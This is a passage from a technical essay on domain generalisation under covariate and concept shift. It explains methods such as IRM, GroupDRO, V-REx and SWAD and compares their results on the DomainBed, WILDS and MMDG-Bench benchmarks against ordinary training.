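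The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking any candidate Φ means fitting a separate last layer in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing w would reduce the loss in any domain:

Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + λ Σₑ [dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]²

In the example, the derivative for the pooled rule is about +0.59 in the first domain and −0.59 in the second, because the rule's predictions are slightly too large in one domain and slightly too small in the other. These derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, so ordinary training leaves the rule unchanged. The penalty adds their squares, which gives about 0.69 for the pooled rule and zero for Y = X₁. Y = X₁ therefore has the lower total loss, including the penalty, once λ exceeds about 41.

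### Why IRM does not target pure covariate shift

The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together differs between those domains, so the example involves concept shift. Krueger and colleagues consider the case where only P(X) changes. The raw input is then already an invariant representation, because with Φ(x) = x the true label rule is the best possible last layer in every domain. IRM's condition therefore does not rule out any classifier that ordinary training would choose with enough data and a well-specified model. Krueger and colleagues conclude that we should not expect methods which only promote invariant prediction to improve on ordinary training under pure covariate shift.

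The example of a cow on a beach may be a case of covariate shift. A sharp photograph shows the cow whether it is on sand or on grass, so the same rule for labelling whole photographs can hold in both places. A network that relies on grass has learned the wrong rule because its training photographs did not rule it out. A representation that keeps the entire photograph still satisfies IRM's condition.

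Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, proved a version of this result. Under covariate shift, the two methods converge to the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. Take a finite set of H candidate predictors, a loss bounded by L, an error tolerance ν and a failure probability δ. A sufficient number of examples for ordinary training is

(8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ)

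For IRM, if H is large, the 2 becomes a 4, which means only 4% more examples with a million candidates and δ = 0.05. Experiments with coloured digits were consistent with this. Neither method was clearly better when the label rule stayed fixed, while IRM did better in three versions where the rule changed. But the proof assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that every domain covers the whole input space, so it does not address the lack of overlap that makes covariate shift hard.

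Arjovsky and colleagues had conceded much of this in the dialogue between two fictional students that closes their paper. The students observe that people usually label images by looking at them, so the label rule is often stable and ordinary training has a good chance of success. They expect trouble when the domains' inputs do not overlap, when data are scarce or when the model family is too small. For the first problem, they hope that a simple last layer learned from separate regions of the input space will also hold elsewhere. That is an extra assumption about the form of the rule, like assuming that a curve is quadratic, and it does not follow from invariance alone.

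If IRM fails on a benchmark, that is therefore weak evidence about covariate shift. There was little theoretical reason to expect IRM to help if the benchmark contains only covariate shift, and if it contains concept shift, the failure may be unrelated to covariate shift.

However, in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, IRM, risk extrapolation and a related method did better than ordinary training in most cases. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained networks to predict how much energy a block of material stores when stretched, given a map of its stiffness. In one experiment, the stiff parts were 90 or 100 times as stiff as the rest in training, and 75 or 50 times as stiff in testing. Another tested at 25 and 10 times, and a third selected the training examples in a biased way. Yuan and colleagues class only the first experiment as covariate shift, but the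 same simulation computes the energy from the map in all three, so the label rule never changes. The theory gives no general reason to expect such gains, but it allows them when data are limited and the test inputs lie outside the training range.

### Training for the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the highest of the training risks instead of their average:

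minimise max over e of Rₑ(θ)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each training domain, raises the weights of domains with high loss and updates the network on the weighted loss. The method suits a test domain that is a mixture of the training domains, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks and so cannot exceed the worst of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this mixture assumption as common when there are several training domains.

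GroupDRO can help with covariate shift if the model family is too small. Suppose again that y = x² and the model is a straight line, and that x is uniform between 0 and 1 for 90% of the examples and between 1 and 2 for the other 10%. Ordinary training gives roughly 1.62x − 0.44, with errors of 0.04 in the first domain and 0.29 in the second. GroupDRO gives 2x − 2/3, with an error of 0.09 in both. GroupDRO's weights, like importance weights, would make no difference to a well-specified model, which here is a quadratic. The weights can matter even for a large network when data is scarce. Krueger and colleagues cite a test on bird photographs in which GroupDRO improved accuracy on rare groups even though the network had fitted its training set perfectly.

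The method is less useful against spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In their example, the predictor that minimises any such average gives X₂ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95, so reweighting the two domains cannot produce Y = X₁.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues designed risk extrapolation (REx) for test domains that differ more than the training domains do. Their first version, MM-REx, extends GroupDRO by allowing negative weights on all but the worst domain. If three domains have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, ordinary training minimises their average, 0.2, and GroupDRO minimises the highest, 0.3. With weights of −1, −1 and 3, which also sum to 1, MM-REx minimises a weighted sum of 0.6. This sum is a guess at the risk if the differences between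 domains continued in the same direction. It equals the average only when the three risks are equal, so minimising it favours similar risks across domains.

The second version, V-REx, penalises differences between the risks directly, and Krueger and colleagues found it simpler, more stable and more effective:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ))

Here m is the number of training domains, and β controls the balance between making the risks low and making them equal. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature usually does better in domains where the feature is more reliable, so the penalty discourages this reliance. V-REx may increase the loss in the easiest domain to bring it closer to the losses in the others.

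Krueger and colleagues claim that REx, unlike IRM, also provides robustness to covariate shift. If a small model fits common inputs well and rare ones badly, its risk will differ between domains that contain different shares of each, and the penalty pushes it to improve on the rare ones. They tested this on three variants of the coloured-digit task with added covariate shift, and V-REx beat IRM in all three. The label rule also changed in those variants, so the result does not isolate covariate shift. When the training domains overlapped little, V-REx did better than chance in only 2% to 24% of the trials in a random search over settings, depending on the variant, and IRM never did.

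The main drawback, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, is that REx cannot distinguish underfitting from noise. A high risk, like the low score at L46, may reflect either poor learning or poor images. The model can fix the problem by learning more only in the first case, but REx applies the same penalty in both.

In the two-input example, the correct rule, Y = X₁, has risks of 10 and 20 because the second domain is noisier, and the variance of these risks is 25. The pooled rule relies on the spurious input, but its risks of 0.92 and 0.96 have a variance of less than 0.001. V-REx therefore prefers the pooled rule for every value of β, although IRM can find the correct one. Krueger and colleagues also proved that equal risks are enough to identify the causes of Y in a linear system, but they assumed that the noise is constant and that the data include three different interventions on every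 input, which would mean thirty interventions for ten inputs. TerraIncognita has only three training cameras, and some take darker and blurrier photographs than others.

### When the invariant features shift

Covariate shift can also affect the features that an invariance method is supposed to keep. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) call this invariant covariate shift in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. Their example is hospitals with different shares of smokers. Smoking may have the same relation to lung cancer at every hospital, while the relation between other patient data and lung cancer varies. Smoking is then an invariant feature, even though its distribution differs between hospitals.

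Suppose a correct predictor has an error rate of 30% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. Its overall error rate is 14% at a hospital where 20% of patients smoke, and 22% at one where 60% smoke. The predictor is equally accurate for each group at both hospitals, but V-REx penalises the difference in overall error. Wong and colleagues find that risk extrapolation can fail for this reason even with unlimited data. IRM in principle avoids this problem with unlimited data, but it may need many more examples to find the right features.

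Their remedy is to weight each patient by how common that kind of patient is at the other hospital. At the first hospital, the weighted error is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 for smokers plus 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 for non-smokers, or 0.068. At the second, it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 plus 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1, also 0.068. Training then penalises differences between these weighted errors. Wong and colleagues proved that if there are more training domains than spurious features, and the domains are sufficiently varied, the method gives spurious features zero weight in a linear model. In a simulation with a large shift, the method soon found an invariant classifier as the sample grew, while ordinary training, IRM and V-REx continued to rely on the spurious feature.

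In practice, nobody knows the invariant features in advance, so the algorithm has to learn them together with the density needed for the weights, and an error in one can degrade the other. The work also shows that finding invariant features does not eliminate covariate shift, because a classifier built on them still has to handle feature values that were rare or absent in training.

### Can these methods find invariant features at all?

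Even if IRM does not help with covariate shift, it might still remove spurious features, as it was designed to do. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) also questioned whether it does this, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, a label generates invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. The learner sees a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each training domain.

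If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features has the same relation to the label in every training domain. A predictor that uses this combination satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the correct one, so IRM selects it. Under this model, IRM could eliminate at most two environmental features with three training cameras, and real scenery surely has more.

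For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to those of the training domains and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the correct predictor on all but about one training input in 10⁵⁴, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In a sufficiently different domain, however, it behaves like one produced by ordinary training, and if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label, it can be wrong on about 97% of inputs. The same construction works against V-REx and similar objectives. It proves that these objectives allow such a predictor, but not that training a real network would produce one.

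Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRM can fail in a much simpler setting with two binary inputs. The first input agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The second agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The ideal form of IRM ignores the second input and has a loss of 0.18 in every domain. Ordinary training has a test loss of 0.28. The linear form of IRM, on which IRMv1 is based, gives the second input even more weight than ordinary training does, and its test loss is 0.38. Even infinitely many training domains do not necessarily solve the problem. However, all three predictors choose the same label for every input and differ only in their confidence, so the failure does not lower accuracy in this example.

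The main defence of IRM is that ordinary training can be worse. Ahuja and colleagues proved that when the spurious features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased however much data it gets. IRM comes close to the correct predictor if the data follow a polynomial model and there are enough domains. But the number of domains required grows as nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial. For ten inputs and degree two, that is on the order of a hundred domains. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that their own guarantee was pessimistic and that two domains were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues add that Rosenfeld's deceptive predictor depends on domains that barely overlap, which lets the network treat each one separately. If they are right, IRM could still help where domains overlap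 substantially, but a large shift between cameras would not leave that much overlap.

Invariance methods also need useful invariant features to exist. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, studied cases where they may not, such as when people disagree about whether a sentence is positive. If one classifier is best in every domain, knowing the domain cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. They suggest this explains why pooled training is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. If the best answer depends on the domain, a classifier that receives a description of the domain can do better. Let γ be the smallest gap in probability between the best label and the runner-up, and ε the chance that two random descriptions give different best labels for the same input. The gain is then at least γε/2, which is six percentage points when γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.3.

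Their experiment on sentiment labels fits the theory. IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL reached 48% to 49% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Adding the annotator's age, upbringing and similar details to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. The gain was much smaller for star ratings of products, where adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. IRM and V-REx therefore address only the kind of concept shift in which some useful features keep the same relation to the label.

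### Averaging weights and staying close to a pretrained model

More recent methods often ignore domain labels and try to keep training from spoiling a good network. SWAD, which Junbum Cha and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages the network's weights over many training steps:

θ̄ = (θₛ + θₛ₊₁ + … + θₜ) / (t − s + 1)

The averaging starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops improving, and ends when that loss begins to rise. Model parameter averaging (MPA) is simpler and usually averages the parameters from every step after a short initial period. Both methods produce a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

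The usual justification for averaging is that it finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. If a new domain moves the best value of some weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 where its curvature is 1, but by 0.5 where its curvature is 100. This justification depends on the loss having a similar shape in the new domain. Covariate shift can change that shape, so a region that is flat in training may not be flat at test time, as in the earlier regression with a feature that hardly varied in training. Averaging may still help in such cases by smoothing out random variation between steps.

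MIRO, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a pretrained network and penalises fine-tuning that loses its features. Let z₀ be the pretrained network's features for an image and z the fine-tuned network's features for the same image. The penalty is

log|Σ| + (z₀ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z₀ − z)

where Σ is a learned matrix that sets how far each feature may move. A larger tolerance makes a given movement cheaper but increases the first term, so the network pays for extra freedom. Cha and colleagues derived the penalty from mutual information, a measure of how much the new features reveal about the old ones.

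CLIPood, from Yang Shu and colleagues (2023), fine-tunes CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a coyote". CLIPood trains only the image part of the model. It requires a larger margin between classes whose names differ more in meaning, so a coyote photograph must be further from "bird" than from "dog". It also averages the model's weights over training, counting those from the beginning and end most, so that the final model keeps some of the influence of the pretrained weights.

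Both methods assume that the pretrained features already work in the test domain. Under covariate shift, pretraining could plausibly make up for the lack of overlap, because a collection of hundreds of millions of images may include scenes like those at the new camera. Pretraining helps less if the label rule changes, because training on many images of coyotes gives a classifier no information about a new biologist's different labels.

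### What each method assumes

The entries for feature matching, IRM and V-REx broadly follow a comparison by Krueger and colleagues.

| Method | What it assumes about the change between domains | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, DANN | Classes look different, but their proportions stay the same | Covariate shift, if the proportions barely change |
| IRM | Some useful features keep the same relation to the label, while others may not | Concept shift |
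| GroupDRO | The test domain is a mixture of the training domains | Both, but only within the range of those mixtures |
| V-REx | Test domains differ in the same ways as training domains, perhaps more strongly, and are about equally noisy | Both |
| Weighted risk invariance | As for IRM, but the invariant features may become more or less common | Both |
| SWAD, MPA | The loss has a similar shape in the test domain | Neither specifically; possibly small shifts of both kinds |
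| MIRO, CLIPood | Pretrained features already work in the test domain | Mainly covariate shift |

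## Do these methods beat ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had proposed more than thirty domain generalisation methods, and most papers included a table in which the new method beat the older ones. The tables were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ran the best-known methods under identical conditions in DomainBed, and hardly any of the reported advantage over ordinary training remained. Results on later benchmarks have been mostly similar, but specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training on some tasks.

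### The DomainBed comparison

DomainBed has seven image datasets. Besides TerraIncognita, DomainNet and OfficeHome, it includes PACS, which has art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS, which combines four older photograph collections. The other two use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by 0 to 75 degrees, with one angle per domain. In Coloured MNIST, the digits' colours predict their labels, but the relation between colour and label differs between domains, so the label rule itself changes.

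The first release, in July 2020, compared nine algorithms using 45,900 trained networks. The 2021 version used 58,000 networks to compare fourteen algorithms: ordinary training and thirteen alternatives, including CORAL, DANN, IRM, GroupDRO and V-REx. For each hidden domain, every algorithm was run with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ, and a fixed rule then selected one of the 20 networks.

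When models were selected using held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets. CORAL did best, at 67.5%. V-REx averaged 65.6%, IRM 65.4% and GroupDRO 64.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point, and that none of the improvements was statistically significant.

The advantage of representation self-challenging (RSC) over ordinary training disappeared in DomainBed's tests. RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most during training, so that it has to learn others. The paper that introduced it reported 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above DomainBed's score for ordinary training. Under DomainBed's conditions, RSC scored 85.2% and ordinary training 85.5%.

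Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ordinary training with the best published score on each of four datasets. Ordinary training averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the published scores. This is weaker evidence about the methods, because some of the older papers had used ResNet-18, a smaller network than DomainBed's ResNet-50. Switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised the average for ordinary training by 3.7 points, a larger gain than any of the thirteen methods gave.

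A method can also tie with ordinary training simply because a search over settings can set its penalty weight to zero, which switches the method off. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods could match ordinary training. Some still fell short on DomainNet, where GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx all scored about 33% to 34%, while ordinary training scored 40.9%.

### Choosing settings without the test domain

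In most of machine learning, an engineer chooses settings by measuring accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation, no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any rule for choosing settings therefore assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and that a method without such a rule is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
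- Leave-one-domain-out selection hides each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Test-domain selection uses labelled images from the test domain. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, but it indicates how much better a choice was available.

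| Method | Training-domain selection | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The one-point claim is slightly too strong. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, CORAL's lead is 1.8 points, mostly because it scored 4.9 points higher on TerraIncognita and 3.0 points higher on Coloured MNIST. CORAL also leads under the other two selection rules. With only three repetitions of the study, a significance test could easily miss a real advantage of this size, so it is safer to conclude that any average advantage is small than that there is none.

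The selection rule often matters more than the method. On TerraIncognita, ordinary training scored 41.4%, 46.1% or 53.0%, depending on the rule. The best of the thirteen alternatives scored 48.6% under training-domain selection. So the 20 networks usually included one that would have worked much better at the new camera, but accuracy at the old cameras did not identify it. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because test-domain selection used a fifth of the test domain's images to choose the network and the rest to score it. This is a practical example of a problem from the theory of covariate shift, that two networks can agree on the training inputs and disagree elsewhere.

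Training-domain selection, the usual rule, can work against methods that try to remove spurious features. On Coloured MNIST, IRM is meant to ignore colour, but colour is useful in the training domains, so a network that ignores it does worse on held-out images from those domains and is not selected. Under this rule, IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. Under test-domain selection, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. IRM's objective did help, but finding the right settings required labels from the test domain. Coloured MNIST is an extreme case of concept shift, and IRM had no such advantage on the photographic datasets under any rule.

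*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that the protocol DomainBed made standard still risks leaking information about the test data, so its results may not accurately reflect how well methods generalise.

### Better baselines and what predicts success

If tuning matters this much, ordinary training might also improve with more care. ERM++, which Piotr Teterwak and colleagues introduced in 2023, still minimises the average loss, but it adjusts the length of training, returns held-out images to the training set after using them for validation, starts from better pretrained weights and averages the weights over time. On five of DomainBed's datasets, these changes raised the average accuracy of ordinary training with a ResNet-50 by more than five points.

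Whether ERM++ counts as ordinary training depends partly on the definition, because it averages weights, as do SWAD and MPA, which are usually classed as domain generalisation methods. But none of its components uses domain labels or is designed to find an invariant pattern. Its success suggests that routine training choices accounted for much of the missing accuracy.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, asked why some ordinarily trained networks generalise better than others. They trained about 12,000 of them on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS, with 100 random combinations of settings for each choice of training domains. They then tested a bound on the error in a new domain that Shai Ben-David and colleagues had proved in 2007, which is a different result from the impossibility theorems:

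target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. Here λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on the two domains, not a penalty weight.

The bound held but was loose, and it predicted target error poorly. Vedantam and colleagues measured predictive power with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a quantity puts the networks in exactly the right order and 0 if it is uninformative. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71 with target error. Adding the divergence, as the theory suggests, reduced the correlation to between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the divergence measure. Including λ raised it to between 0.2 and 0.5, but calculating λ requires labels from the target domain.

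The divergence can be misleading because a large covariate shift is harmless if the inputs move in a direction that does not affect the classifier's predictions. Suppose all the source points lie on the left of a page and all the target points on the right, and one horizontal line separates the two classes on both sides. A vertical line separates the domains perfectly, so the divergence is as large as possible, but a classifier that learned the horizontal line makes no mistakes in the target domain.

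In these experiments λ was usually small, so a single classifier using the networks' features could have done well in both domains, but ordinary training did not necessarily find it. This agrees with the last-layer experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

The correlation of 0.71 is some evidence that better classifiers are more robust. It is probably inflated, because random settings produce some poor networks that do badly on both the source and target domains. Networks with the same accuracy on the source domains still differed considerably on the target.

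### WILDS: hospitals, cameras and code

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets, pointing out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One has 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras, compared with four locations in TerraIncognita. Others contain tissue slides from five hospitals, satellite images from different years and regions, and computer code from 8,421 repositories.

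Koh and colleagues also preferred to measure in-domain accuracy by adding some test-domain data to the training set and testing on the rest of the test domain. The more common method is to test a classifier on held-out data from the training domains and subtract its score on the new domains. This overstates the effect of the shift if the new domains are simply harder. For example, wheat heads are harder to find in densely planted fields. Koh and colleagues could not use their preferred method for every dataset. For the camera traps they used the common one, which is reasonable there because they assigned cameras to training and testing at random, so neither group should be harder on average. It is less reliable for the tissue slides, which come from only five hospitals.

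The table below gives accuracy in percent, except for the camera traps, where it gives the F1 score averaged over species. F1 combines how many of a species' animals the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

| Shift | Ordinary training, in-domain | Ordinary training, new domains | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
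| Hospitals (tumours) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Laboratory batches (cell images) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Later years (satellite images, worst region) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Ordinary training lost between 7 and 23 points in new domains, and the only improvement over it in the table was CORAL's small gain on camera traps. The alternatives did not even reliably match ordinary training here, since IRM halved the camera-trap score. These scores date from the benchmark's release, when standard networks were much smaller than today's.

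Specialised methods helped on one WILDS dataset, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. The score is the accuracy for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy, and GroupDRO raised it from 56.0% to 70.0%. But the demographic groups also appear in the training data, so the dataset tests fairness to minorities within known domains. Koh and colleagues say CORAL and IRM made gains on this dataset because their versions of these methods showed the network more examples from the minority groups.

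One of the gaps has little to do with new domains. For star ratings of Amazon reviews, the benchmark compares average accuracy (71.9%) with accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile (53.8%). Koh and colleagues found similar accuracy for poorly served reviewers whether or not the training data included them. Some people's ratings are harder to predict, so a gap of about 18 points would exist without any shift.

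For WILDS, Koh and colleagues deliberately chose ten datasets on which ordinary training does badly. They list several real shifts that they left out because accuracy hardly fell, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS therefore shows that serious failures occur in practice, but not how common they are, and its average gap is not evidence of how classifiers usually perform under shift.

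WILDS also differs from DomainBed on how to choose settings. It uses a separate group of unseen domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and this worked as well as or better than using held-out data from the training domains. In DomainBed, hiding a training domain usually led to worse choices. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. With hundreds of cameras, a held-out group gives a fair idea of what a new camera will be like, but hiding one camera out of three leaves only two for training.

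### MMDG-Bench

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made the same comparison for classifiers that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, on 95 tasks, each a combination of training domains, test domain and signals. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose between them using only held-out data from the training domains. They then retrained the chosen version with two more random seeds and averaged the three results.

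The benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers three kinds of problem:

- In EPIC-Kitchens, the classifier recognises actions such as cutting and pouring, filmed in three kitchens. In HAC, it recognises actions such as eating and swimming, performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters.
- In HUST Motor, it identifies which of six conditions a motor is in, such as a faulty bearing or a bent rotor, from vibration and sound. Each of four running speeds is a domain.
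- In the sentiment task, it decides whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative. The three datasets are domains, two of them in English and one in Chinese.

The benchmark also includes an oracle for each task. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap to that oracle the best specialised method closed.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
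|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (video and audio) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% | 45% |
| HAC (video and audio) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| HUST Motor | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

Dong and colleagues conclude from these results that specialised methods offer only "marginal" improvements over ordinary training. That is fair for HAC and sentiment, but not for motor faults or the kitchens. On motor faults, the best method, MOOSA, reduced the error rate from 30% to 22%. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one signal from another. In the kitchens, the best method closed almost half of the gap.

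The table overstates the advantage of the specialised methods, because it reports the best of eight, chosen using the test scores. The rankings also change a lot between tasks. MBCD, which distils knowledge between the signals, came first in the kitchens but last of the nine on motor faults, behind ordinary training. GMP, which adjusts how strongly each signal influences training, came second on motor faults but was about three points worse than ordinary training on sentiment. An engineer choosing a method before seeing the new domain faces the same difficulty as one choosing the settings.

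Still, a few methods beat ordinary training fairly regularly, though their advantage depends on the network and is sometimes negligible. The benchmark reports ten average accuracies for training on several domains: four combinations of signals for each of the two action datasets, plus motor faults and sentiment. Three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had higher accuracy than ordinary training in all ten. JAT uses DANN's idea of hiding the domain, both on each signal separately and on the combined features. When Dong and colleagues repeated some of the video and audio tests with transformers, a newer type of network, MOOSA fell about a point below ordinary training on both datasets. JAT stayed ahead, but by only 0.04 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on HAC.

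The small gain on HAC may also be real. Dong and colleagues note that MOOSA's two-point lead is comparable to the variation between random seeds, which is 1.3 points for MOOSA and 1.6 for ordinary training. But MOOSA and another method, SimMMDG, took the top two places with all three seeds. If all nine methods were equally good, the same two would take the top places every time in only about one study in 1,300. However, the three runs used the same settings, so a lucky choice of settings could have helped these two methods each time.

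More varied training data helped more than a better method. On the kitchen data, training on two domains instead of one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 8.5 points, while switching to the best method added 5.1. On HAC, the figures were 7.4 and 2.0. On motor faults, ordinary training averaged 42.6% accuracy with data from one speed, 27 points lower than with data from three. For one pair of speeds it scored 4.9%, below the 17% expected from random guessing among six conditions. Extra domains also bring extra examples, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of variety, but the flow cytometry experiments, which held the number of examples fixed, support the same conclusion.

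A method that does better under one shift may do worse under another. Dong and colleagues blurred the test videos in HAC, which changes the input but not the action. Ordinary training lost 8.8 points, while SimMMDG, which had been second on clear videos, lost 12.8 and fell to seventh.

### Two readings of a tie

A tie between specialised methods and ordinary training has two possible explanations. Ordinary training may generalise badly, with the alternatives no better, or it may already generalise about as well as the training data permit, so that the alternatives cannot improve on it. People often take a tie as evidence that classifiers are not robust, which assumes the first explanation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recognised both possibilities and asked which was correct.

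The theory of covariate shift predicts that specialised methods will tie with ordinary training, both in Ge and colleagues' theorem on well-specified models and in the argument that IRM has no advantage if only the inputs change. Someone who believes that good classifiers are robust to covariate shift should therefore expect such ties, and finding them does not refute that belief.

The gap to the oracle can separate the two explanations, because it measures how far the tied methods fall short. On HAC, ordinary training and the best alternative are within about two points of each other, but both are more than 20 points below the oracle, so both are failing. The same is true of TerraIncognita, where Teterwak and colleagues found a gap of 34 points. On OfficeHome, their best method slightly exceeded the oracle, so a tie there would not indicate failure.

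Both situations can occur within one dataset. With video and audio, ordinary training scored 57.5% in the first of the three kitchens and 60.7% in the third. The oracle scored 60.2% and 76.8%, so the gaps are about 3 and 16 points. The smaller gap may make ordinary training look better than it is, because the first kitchen's oracle had far fewer examples to learn from. That kitchen has 1,978 video clips, while the other two, on which the classifier was trained, have 8,116 between them.

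A win over ordinary training is more informative than a tie. MOOSA gained eight points on motor faults using the same recordings as ordinary training, with none from the new speed. Those recordings therefore contained useful information that ordinary training did not use, which counts against the claim that ordinary training is already as robust as it can be. This evidence about robustness is not conclusive, because a method can also gain by being a better classifier at every speed, old and new.

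A large gap also does not prove that a classifier failed to learn the label rule, because the oracle also learns any peculiarities of the test domain's labels. If the rule differs there, part of the gap is due to concept shift, and robustness to covariate shift would not close that part.

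## Do the benchmarks test covariate shift or something else?

If domain generalisation benchmarks change the label rule as well as the inputs, low scores on them are weak evidence that classifiers are not robust to covariate shift. This objection is decisive for Coloured MNIST, where we can work out the label rule exactly before and after the shift, but much weaker for most of the photographic datasets.

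### Coloured MNIST

In Coloured MNIST, digits 0 to 4 form class 0 and digits 5 to 9 form class 1, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a digit's shape agrees with its label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

Take a digit whose shape and colour both indicate class 1. The two classes are equally common, and shape and colour err independently, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of class 1 in the 90% domain and at test:

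training: 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.96

test: 0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25

The best label for this image is therefore class 1 in training and class 0 at test, so this is concept shift. The best label also flips for the other three combinations of shape and colour. There is also some covariate shift, because shape and colour agree on 70% of the digits in that training domain but only 30% of the test digits.

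Colour is more reliable than shape in both training domains, so the best classifier for the training data follows colour whenever the two conflict. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. The ordinarily trained network in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* behaved much like this, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A network that saw the digits only in grey reached 73.0%, close to the 75% that a perfect reader of shapes would get. (DomainBed's score of 51.5% is higher because it averages over three hidden domains, and in two of them colour usually agrees with the label.)

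So ordinary training more or less learned the label rule of its training domains, but the classifier was then tested under a different rule. The only sign that colour might be unreliable was the difference between 90% and 80%, which ordinary training does not use.

### Pixels and features

The cow on a beach doesn't change the rule for labelling whole photographs, though it looks like the same problem because the link between background and label has changed.

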